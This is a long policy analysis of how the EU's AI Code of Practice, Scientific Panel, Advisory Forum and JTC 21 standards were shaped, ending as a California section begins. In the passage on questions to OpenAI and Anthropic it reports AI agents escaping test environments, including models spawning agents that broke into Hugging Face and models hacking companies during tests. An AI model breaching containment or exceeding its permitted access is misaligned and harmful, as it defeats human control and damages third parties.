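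Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that this gave the companies too much credit. The Act binds them whether they sign or not, and refusing to sign would have meant extra work. Nemitz and Oueslati also allege that, near the end, the Commission gave a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a former Commission director, so he may have known people involved, but the article offers no documents to support the claim.

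Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. The Code that Google accepted still required external evaluation, although the drafters had already removed the dataset check and taken discrimination off the mandatory list.

### Academics without a mandate

Ebers objected that academics, many of them without experience of law or technical standards, were leading the drafting of a Code that would shape how the Commission enforces the Act. The drafters had only the vague terms of Article 56 to guide them, whereas an EU regulation sets procedures for writing harmonised standards. He also complained that the drafting lacked input from the European Parliament and oversight by national governments.

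The last complaint is overstated. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the chairs presented their work to national experts on 27 November 2024, to the AI Board on 10 December and to a working group of the Parliament the next day. The Board later assessed the finished Code. These meetings gave elected politicians and governments a chance to object, but not the power to amend the text. On legal expertise, the two academics who shared the copyright work, Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, are law professors.

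Ebers's constitutional argument depended on the Commission's power to give the Code general validity through an implementing act, which may not add to the law it implements. The Commission no longer has that power, so the argument is weaker than it was. His practical point still holds, because the thirteen experts have in effect decided what a non-signatory's own evaluation method will be compared with.

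Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) is more favourable. The London policy institute acknowledges the accusations of privileged access, and reports that some participants praised the openness of the process but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier. It still thinks the Code could play a vital role in global AI governance. A code can be useful whoever influenced it, so this assessment does not show how free the experts were to decide its content.

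### The complaint about the consultants

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help with the process. In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes the complaint's main allegations.

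Wavestone announced in 2023 that it would help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicts of interest that might harm the work.

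How much these ties matter depends on what the consultants did. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings, handled communications, and reviewed or summarised participants' written comments for the drafters. The last task could have affected the Code, because the chairs had three weeks to consider 354 submissions and may have relied on summaries, which can make an objection look common or marginal. Nobody has published evidence that the consultants slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, but could be problematic from a democratic point of view.

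The Ombudswoman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. In 2026 she named three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concerned energy reporting under the Code, the development of AI standards, and the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids.

### What outsiders can check

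The three drafts are public, so anyone can see when a requirement changed, and the second draft often gives reasons. It is much harder to find out who said what to the chairs. The Commission promised in December 2024 to share the minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, but participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received them. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names that appeared on her screen during meetings and looked them up later to find possible allies.

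The Commission does hold such records. In December 2025, a researcher asked it for participant lists, minutes and written submissions. In February 2026, the Commission proposed narrowing the request to 15 documents, although participants had sent more than 350 submissions on the first draft alone.

The largest gap in the public drafts is between the third version and the final one. After comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, the drafters worked for more than three months without publishing another version. The dataset check disappeared during that time, and the public drafts cannot show whether the companies, the Commission's lawyers or the experts themselves wanted it removed.

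## What can the EU's Scientific Panel make the Commission do?

The Scientific Panel can make the Commission's AI Office consider the panel's formal warning about a model, and give reasons if it refuses to seek information from a company. The panel cannot make the Commission investigate a company, adopt a particular test or change a rule. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 to help the AI Office enforce the rules, after the thirteen experts who wrote the Code of Practice had finished in July 2025. By late November 2026 the panel had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission had not announced any opinion or warning from it.

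### Who can refuse the panel

The panel's powers come from the AI Act and Implementing Regulation 2025/454, in which the European Commission set the panel's procedures. The vote counts in the table are for a full panel of 60 members. A rapporteur is the member who leads a piece of work, usually with two contributors.

| Power | Support needed | Who can refuse | Duty to give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
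| Advise on classifying and testing models | Left to the panel's rules of procedure | The AI Office, by not following the advice | None stated |
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 members | The AI Office, by closing the alert | None stated |
| Ask for information from a provider | A rapporteur, with the approval of 20 members | The AI Office | Yes, if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate |
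| Evaluate a model | No vote, because the Commission appoints individual members | The Commission, by not appointing them | None stated |

### Advice on classification and testing

*Article 68*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, gives the panel the job of advising on how to classify models and contributing to the benchmarks, tools and templates for evaluating them, but none of this advice is binding.

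Suppose developers test whether a model can break into a computer network by giving it one attempt at each exercise. The panel advises the Office to allow ten attempts, because a real attacker would keep trying. If the Office uses ten attempts whenever it checks a developer's results, developers will probably do the same, even though the Act hasn't changed. The Office could also ignore the advice, and unlike the US Environmental Protection Agency, which has to answer its air-quality committee, it has no explicit duty to explain why.

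National authorities can also ask for the panel's help. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, given the panel's capacity. If it refuses, it must give the authority its reasons. Governments may have to pay for the help. The 2026 amendments tie the price to what the Commission pays the experts, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

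### Qualified alerts

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the panel to the AI Office about a particular model. *Article 90* lets the panel issue one if it has reason to suspect that the model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk.

Some alerts from the panel can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute explains in *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). This could give a company duties it does not currently have. The panel can start the process that decides which companies have these extra duties, but it cannot change the duties themselves.

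An alert needs the support of a majority of all the panel's members. On a panel of 60, that means 31 votes, and missing the vote has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules must also cover voting by "silence procedure", which usually means that anyone who does not object by a deadline counts as agreeing. If the panel used that procedure for alerts, 31 votes would be much easier to reach.

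The implementing regulation then sets out what the AI Office must do:

1. The Office receives the alert through a secure online interface and has two weeks to process it.
2. It can ask the panel for more information. The alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it, and the two weeks run only from then.
3. The Office decides whether to demand information from the provider, evaluate the model or request measures to deal with the risk.
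4. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel then advise the Commission on the measures.
5. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

If the Office asked a question on the thirteenth day, it would therefore get another two weeks once the panel had answered, and the regulation does not limit how many times the Office may ask. The regulation also does not require the Office to tell the panel why it closed an alert. This omission looks deliberate, or at least odd, because the same regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for information or a national authority's request for help. A court might find a duty to give the panel reasons elsewhere in EU law, perhaps by extending the *Pfizer* ruling.

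National governments could put some pressure on the Office through the Board, which can give the Commission its opinion on an alert. But the Office has to inform the Board only before it acts on an alert, not when it rejects one, so governments may never hear about rejected alerts.

### Requests for information

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the panel can ask the Commission to question a company, and the Commission "may" agree. The panel cannot question a company directly. A company the Commission questions has to answer and can face a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

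The rapporteur needs the approval of a third of the members, or 20 out of 60. The request has to show that the rapporteur could not do the work without the information and is not asking for more than the work requires. The AI Office again has two weeks, and must consider the company's trade secrets. If it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, it has to give the panel its reasons. It also reports regularly to the Board on the requests it receives and how it handles them.

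This is the closest the panel comes to a right to an answer. But even if the Office finds the request justified, the regulation allows it to prepare a demand to the company without obliging it to. The Office can also withhold the company's answer from the rapporteur if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

If the Office does share the answer, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see it, and only for a limited time. That could make it hard to turn evidence into an alert. If the three of them concluded from a developer's test results that a model is dangerous, they would need 28 more votes from colleagues who are not allowed to read those results. Companies have good reason to want their secrets kept to three people, but the other members would have to make a serious decision largely on trust.

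### Evaluations by individual members

The AI Office can also test a model itself, after consulting the Board. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* mentions an alert from the panel as a particular reason to do so. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out the tests.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) could give evaluators very wide access. The Commission can demand a model's source code and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and can ask for everything the company's own employees can use. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

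The Commission normally has to find evaluators through an open call or a public tender, but it can appoint panel members as evaluators directly. They then work for the Commission, not the panel, so the other members have no vote on how they test the model. If the appointment could bias an expert's current work for the panel, the Commission must give that work to someone else. A company can object that an evaluator is not independent, but this is grounds for removing the evaluator only if the company proves it "manifestly and unequivocally".

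An evaluator has to decide how long to let a model attempt a task, which tools to give it, and what counts as success. If the Commission relies on the results, other companies may treat those choices as the standard they have to meet. Panel members who make these choices could therefore influence the content of the rules without the panel issuing an opinion. Their influence would also be hard to trace, because a company facing a fine has no right to see the panel's internal documents, although the Commission can disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

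### Whose agenda the panel follows

Article 68 forbids panel members to take instructions from anyone, which protects their conclusions, but the Commission has much more control over what they work on. The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, also provides its secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

The implementing regulation is inconsistent about who appoints rapporteurs. Under one article, the Commission appoints them in consultation with the panel's chair, while other articles refer to the secretariat. This hardly matters in practice, because both halves of the secretariat belong to the Commission. The Commission also appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure.

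Members can start work on an alert without anyone's permission, but the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so work that members start themselves is unpaid. They may also be unable to get information, because only an appointed rapporteur can ask for it and the regulation does not guarantee a rapporteur for work that the panel starts itself. Three members can ask the chair for a public hearing to gather evidence, but a company is unlikely to reveal information there that it wants to hide.

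These arrangements make instrumental use of the panel easier, since officials can ask it the questions they need answered. They also make it easier to keep the panel busy with convenient questions.

### What the Commission must publish

The secretariat has to publish the following on a Commission website "without undue delay":

- members' names, CVs and declarations of interests
- the panel's rules of procedure
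- opinions and recommendations from the panel's tasks under Article 68
- who took part in hearings, and the conclusions

The duty to publish opinions does not apply where publication would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". The regulation does not define these interests. An official could sensibly use the exception to withhold a method for testing whether a model helps people build biological weapons, but could also use it to withhold an opinion that embarrasses the Commission during trade talks with the United States. The regulation also does not make clear whether the Commission may withhold a whole opinion or only the sensitive passages.

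The documents that the EU has promised to publish do not include votes, minutes or the Office's reasons for refusing a request. It is unclear whether they include alerts. Warning the Office is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68, but an alert may not count as an "opinion" or a "recommendation". Researchers used published minutes to measure how often the US Food and Drug Administration followed its committees' advice, but they could not do the same for the Scientific Panel from these documents.

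The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, listed the members' names, biographies and declarations of interests, but no rules of procedure, opinions or alerts.

### The dispute over who should sit on it

In September 2024, well before the Commission appointed anyone to the panel, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) warned it in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. The ICCL thought the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest in such a field and should exclude anyone who had one. Otherwise, the ICCL warned, companies would challenge decisions in court by arguing that the panel was not impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case that March.

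The Commission adopted less strict rules. During their two-year term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare other interests, including relevant circumstances of close family. These rules do not disqualify a scientist whose contract with a developer ended just before the term began. When the Commission appoints an evaluator, however, it must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

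Kai Zenner, an adviser to a Member of the European Parliament, was less worried about industry ties. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), he argued that the best researchers often have research grants from AI companies or contracts to test the companies' models. He thought this need not be a problem if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. The voting rules partly support his view, because a few biased members could not block an alert that most of the others wanted. A single biased rapporteur or evaluator could do much more damage, which is a reason to take the ICCL's warning seriously for those jobs.

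Zenner complained mainly about nationality quotas. The Commission needed national governments to approve the implementing regulation, and he says they used this to demand the quotas. The Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable candidates apply and the panel can still cover the necessary expertise. Their nationals must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have someone who knew enough about the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use the exception for expertise and to look for younger researchers who had tested such models themselves.

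The list of members includes at least one person from each of the 27 EU countries, and one each from Iceland and Norway. Seven countries have the maximum of three: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Citizens of other countries fill 11 of the 12 seats open to them, including two Americans, two Britons and two Canadians. Without the names of the hundreds of people who applied, it is impossible to judge whether the nationality quotas kept out better candidates.

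The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. At least two members, Yoshua Bengio and Céline Castets-Renard, had helped write the Code of Practice. They know better than most people what its drafters meant, but if the AI Office asks the panel whether one of the Code's tests is good enough, the two will be judging work they took part in.

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

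The panel's first public task concerned AI agents that had escaped their test environments. In the best-known case, two OpenAI models generated more than 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Officials said both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

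The AI Office began using its new powers without waiting for the panel to meet about these incidents. On 29 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, as Mondaq reported in *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations, and how they monitored models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

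On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen and discussed the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. The panel then contributed questions to new requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that the requests asked about every case of a model breaching containment, whether each breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

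News reports disagree about when this happened. In October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the Office had followed the panel's advice in asking about security, external evaluation and monitoring. But the August requests covered those subjects, and the Office had sent them six weeks before the special meeting. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen later told journalists in Lisbon that the specific questions about the incidents went out on Friday 6 November. Her date fits the Commission's account better.

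The panel probably influenced the November requests, because the timing fits and the Commission credits it with contributing questions. How much is harder to say, because nobody has published a list of the questions that came from the panel. Virkkunen gave a reason for the requests that did not depend on the panel. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Officials could have decided for themselves to ask how many incidents there had been. The Commission has not mentioned a formal request backed by 20 panel members, and it did not need one, because it can question a company on its own authority.

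A dispute over the same incidents shows that the panel's technical advice leaves much to officials. Some lawyers argued that the Act does not cover models that a company is still testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Office would not apply the rules during tests, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Panel members can help establish whether and how a model escaped. Whether the Act then applies is a legal question. The answer could matter more to developers than any test, and there is no sign that the panel helped to reach it.

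The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office told members which of its priorities needed scientific advice and invited them to suggest other topics. The members spent the afternoon deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no opinion or alert. The publication rules have gaps, so the panel may have issued an alert in private, but it was evidently still planning much of its work.

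There is evidence so far that the AI Office consults the panel when it investigates companies, and that it did so about a real problem within months of appointing the panel. That looks like instrumental use, though a panel of famous scientists also helps a new enforcer look competent. There is no public evidence yet that the panel has changed a test, a threshold or a reporting deadline. Its advice on classification could eventually inform any Commission decision to amend the compute threshold.

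### Ethics advice without these powers

A week before the panel's November meeting, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and another advisory body, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, gave the Commission much broader advice. They published a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The European Group on Ethics advises the Commission on ethical questions, on request or on its own initiative.

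The two groups want the Commission to enforce the AI Act effectively and resist outside pressure to weaken it. They would let low-risk uses of AI spread faster, but want stronger testing and human oversight for systems that are highly autonomous or hard to withdraw. They also recommend that Europe build its own capacity to evaluate models, so it does not have to rely on the companies that make them.

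The ethics group only makes recommendations. On the Scientific Panel, 31 votes would oblige the AI Office to consider a warning, and 20 would entitle the panel to reasons for a refusal. The ethics group has no equivalent powers, and its members have no special access to a company's test results or to jobs evaluating the company's models.

The ethics group has more freedom to discuss what the rules should be, whereas the Scientific Panel's job is to help apply existing rules. For example, the joint statement calls for learning from near misses as well as failures. The Code of Practice makes near-miss reporting optional, so following this advice could mean asking companies for more than the Code does.

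## Who writes the technical standards behind AI law, and what part do advisers play?

Experts on the European committee JTC 21 write the technical standards that support the AI Act. National standards bodies appoint these experts, many of whom work for companies that will have to follow the standards. Advisers chosen by the European Commission have had very little say. The Commission's own officials check the drafts, although it has hired consultants to do this in other fields. The Commission is also supposed to consult the Advisory Forum before requesting standards, but it appointed the Forum only after making its two main requests for AI.

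### How a draft gains legal effect

The first AI standard to complete the whole process was EN 18286, which describes a quality management system. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have one, meaning written procedures for such things as testing a system and approving changes to it. The standard went through six steps:

1. The Commission sent a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It made its first AI request in May 2023 and replaced it in 2025.
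2. A working group of JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC had set up in 2021, wrote a draft.
3. The national bodies invited comments on the draft in a "public enquiry", which began on 30 October 2025, according to the catalogue entry iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*.
4. The national bodies voted on the final text. A later entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that the vote closed on 11 June 2026.
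5. The Commission assessed whether the standard met its request and reflected the Act.
6. The Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with effect from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The last step creates the presumption of conformity. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm note, a provider that implements EN 18286 is now presumed to meet Article 17.

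Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If it follows EN 18286, an inspector who thinks its quality management breaks the law has to show why, whereas if it uses its own procedures, the company has to prove that they are good enough. This presumption of compliance does not cover the data used to train the software, because that falls under Article 10, which needs a separate standard. The presumption also has little practical effect until the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin.

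Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, warned in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* that a company could complete every step a standard requires for finding bias and still sell a harmful system. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, agreed that a focus on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce.

Citation also makes a privately written standard part of EU law. In the *James Elliott* case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must monitor the work on harmonised standards in detail and check the final drafts. A national government or the European Parliament can still object after citation, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard.

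### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21's working groups draft the standards, and the experts in them speak for themselves and their employers. Delegations from the national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, vote on the drafts.

A multinational company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Large companies can also hire consultants, who do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

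CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own, mostly by searching LinkedIn. It found 143 people who said they were involved or whom others described as involved.

| Employer | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
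| All others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 55% of the experts listed. Nearly a quarter of the company employees worked for US corporations, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM. The Commission spoke of more than 200 experts, so the list is incomplete. It leaves out people who never mention the committee online.

When Corporate Europe Observatory was preparing its report, the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority among the experts, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026, however, it told the European Ombudswoman that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. The results are on a platform that outsiders cannot open, and the Commission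 did not say how many experts had replied.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had described themselves as independent, only the 54 company employees would count as industry, and everyone else would make up 62%. The questionnaire's results would then be compatible with the campaigners' figures, but "independent" would include people companies may be paying.

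CEN and CENELEC have defended the committee's openness. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) said that JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups receive EU money to take part. They cannot vote, but one of them, Small Business Standards, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning.

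Headcounts are a rough guide to influence. A participant in one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote standards. A company that can pay someone to draft full-time may therefore have more influence than several charities whose staff can attend only the main meetings.

### The dispute over an international standard

The history of EN 18286 is better evidence of who can change a text. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed when JTC 21 took up the subject. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had pushed hard for Europe to use it. Companies that sell in many countries would rather follow one standard than several. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and also served as JTC 21's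 editor on the same subject.

Other experts objected that the international standard did not fit the AI Act. Hallensleben said it dealt with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. The standard also defines "risk" as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company using the standard's definition might weigh the harm to a rejected job applicant against its own lost profit.

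JTC 21 eventually agreed to review the international text line by line, keep what fitted and depart from the rest. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission separately assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for meeting Article 17.

The companies did not get their first choice, despite their numbers and their editor. But the text of the Act supported the experts who resisted them, and the Commission would probably have refused to cite a standard it considered unsuitable. Experts may have neither support on a question the Act leaves open, such as how much bias is acceptable. International texts have also remained an important starting point. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones, and company employees had edited six of the seven international texts whose editors were listed.

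### Who checks the drafts against the law

The Commission can hire outside consultants to assess whether a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements. It used the consultancy Ernst & Young for earlier standards. Ernst & Young also had several people on JTC 21 and worked for companies in the industry, so Corporate Europe Observatory asked about a conflict of interest. The Commission replied that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

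The European Commission told the Ombudswoman that it would assess the standards in-house, using staff from the AI Office and its Joint Research Centre. These officials use a checklist written for consultants. Under the checklist, a standard should, among other things, be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, avoid reinterpreting the law, and include tests that other people can reproduce.

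In February 2025, about a dozen officials used the checklist to review every draft AI standard. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. Seven officials are also registered as observers on JTC 21, where they explain the Act to the experts and point out problems early. The Commission says that these observers do not vote or draft, and that it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard as long as the standard respects the law.

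This arrangement avoids the consultants' conflicts of interest and makes a finished standard less likely to fail its assessment. But five of the seven observers come from a unit that also helps assess the standards, and officials who spent years explaining the Act to the committee may find it hard to reject the result. A consultant with no ties to the industry would have been more independent, though possibly less knowledgeable.

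### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum is the only body of outside advisers with a formal role in commissioning these standards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), Articles 40 and 41 of the Act provide for the Commission to consult the Forum when preparing a request for standards and when drafting "common specifications". These are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself if the standards are missing or inadequate.

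The Commission announced the Forum's members on 1 June 2026, so the Forum had no part in either of the main requests. The 2023 request predates the Act, and the Council of the EU dates the second to the spring of 2025, about a year before the appointments. The Commission probably broke no rule, because the Act's articles on standards and on the Forum did not yet apply. The Commission also says that it consults the four EU-funded organisations before it makes a request. But a request determines which subjects a standard must cover, and by June 2026 JTC 21 had already approved or was drafting the standards requested.

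The Forum has also had no common specifications to comment on. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. A new request for standards is more likely to give the Forum its first chance to comment. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, calls on the Commission to request further standards to help companies whose products fall under both the Act and older product safety laws.

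Even then, the Forum's position will be fairly weak. Article 67, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, allows it to prepare opinions when the Commission or the AI Board requests them, but does not mention opinions on its own initiative. The Forum must publish an annual report, but the article does not require the Commission to explain why it rejects the Forum's advice. CEN and CENELEC, which receive the standardisation requests, also have permanent seats on the Forum that advises on them.

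The law requires the Advisory Forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants, and 36 of those members represent registered non-profits, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, a civil society organisation with a seat on the Forum, complains that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that promote rights and the public interest. Non-profit registration is an imperfect measure of whether a group does so, because a trade association can also be a non-profit and a public university may not be registered as one.

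ECNL also criticises the Commission for taking nine months after applications closed to finish choosing members. Because of the delay, the Forum missed the debate over the 2026 amendments. In July 2026 the Forum still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure.

### The rush to finish

JTC 21's standards were due by April 2025, but the second request moved the deadline to August 2026. In October 2025, with most of the work still unfinished, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could then make final comments on each draft before the public enquiry.

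The boards also shortened the end of the process. If the national bodies support a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC said that JTC 21 would then address any enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

Suppose a patients' group notices during the enquiry that a test for medical software ignores children. The committee could normally correct the test before the vote, but under the shortened procedure the first version could gain legal effect with the mistake in it. The shortened procedure also gives the small drafting group more influence, because other experts have less time to change its text. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus. EN 18286 seems not to have used the shortened procedure, since the catalogue records a formal vote.

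The delay also changed the law. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. The timing would then have depended partly on how fast JTC 21 worked. According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, legislators instead chose fixed dates, the first of which is in December 2027, 16 months later than the original date.

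JTC 21 cannot decide when a statute applies, but its delays helped providers get that extra time. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies had deliberately slowed the work because they preferred international standards. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with that suspicion, but it could also have been an honest disagreement over a difficult text. If the remaining standards are unfinished in December 2027, providers will have to comply without them.

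EN 18286 came out in July 2026. That month, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described it as part of a broader suite of standards. In early December, Arthur Cox was still reporting its citation as the first for the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models have the Code of Practice as a stopgap, but no equivalent code covers the duties on high-risk systems.

### What outsiders can see

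Outsiders can find out how a European standard changed, but they have great difficulty finding out why. For example, anyone who obtains the final EN 18286 can compare it with the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), which is on the Greek standards body's website. The comparison would not show who asked for a change, because CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the bodies that take part. The reasons for changes to the Code of Practice were easier to study because its chairs explained many of them.

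In its January 2025 *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, the European Commission called transparency a key principle of standard-setting. Yet when JTC 21's experts use information from a meeting that the official minutes leave out, their code of conduct forbids them to reveal who else took part or whom those people work for. The minutes are not public either. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were so broad that they prevented even discussion of who was on the committee.

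Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of the working group that wrote EN 18286. The Commission replied in August 2025 that it did not hold them. It later added that it would have to refuse access to preparatory documents anyway, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

The campaigners took the matter to the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho. They wanted rules on conflicts of interest and on the disclosure of members and minutes, like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the AI companies, whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason to let the companies' employees take part, but it does little to justify hiding who employs them.

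The law on disclosure is unsettled. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the disclosure of finished harmonised standards that form part of EU law. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

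The European Ombudswoman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its review of their work was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her suggestions are not binding, so the membership of JTC 21 may well stay secret.

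China publishes more about who drafts its standards. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes security standards for generative AI. The foreword of a Chinese national standard normally names the organisations that drafted it, so researchers can see whether an AI company took part. TC260 also publishes drafts for comment, which lets researchers compare versions. But they can't tell from a list of drafters which one proposed a requirement, or whether an outside comment changed it.

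## Did California's expert working group shape its frontier AI law?

California's expert working group probably helped turn a narrow bill into a law on safety disclosure and incident reporting for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener added most of the disclosure and reporting duties to his bill, SB 53, three weeks after the group published its final report in June 2025. But most of the ideas predated the group, and legislators weakened or removed several of them after business groups objected. The most important one they removed was a requirement for independent audits, which a committee had added and justified by quoting the working group.

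### From a veto to a signature

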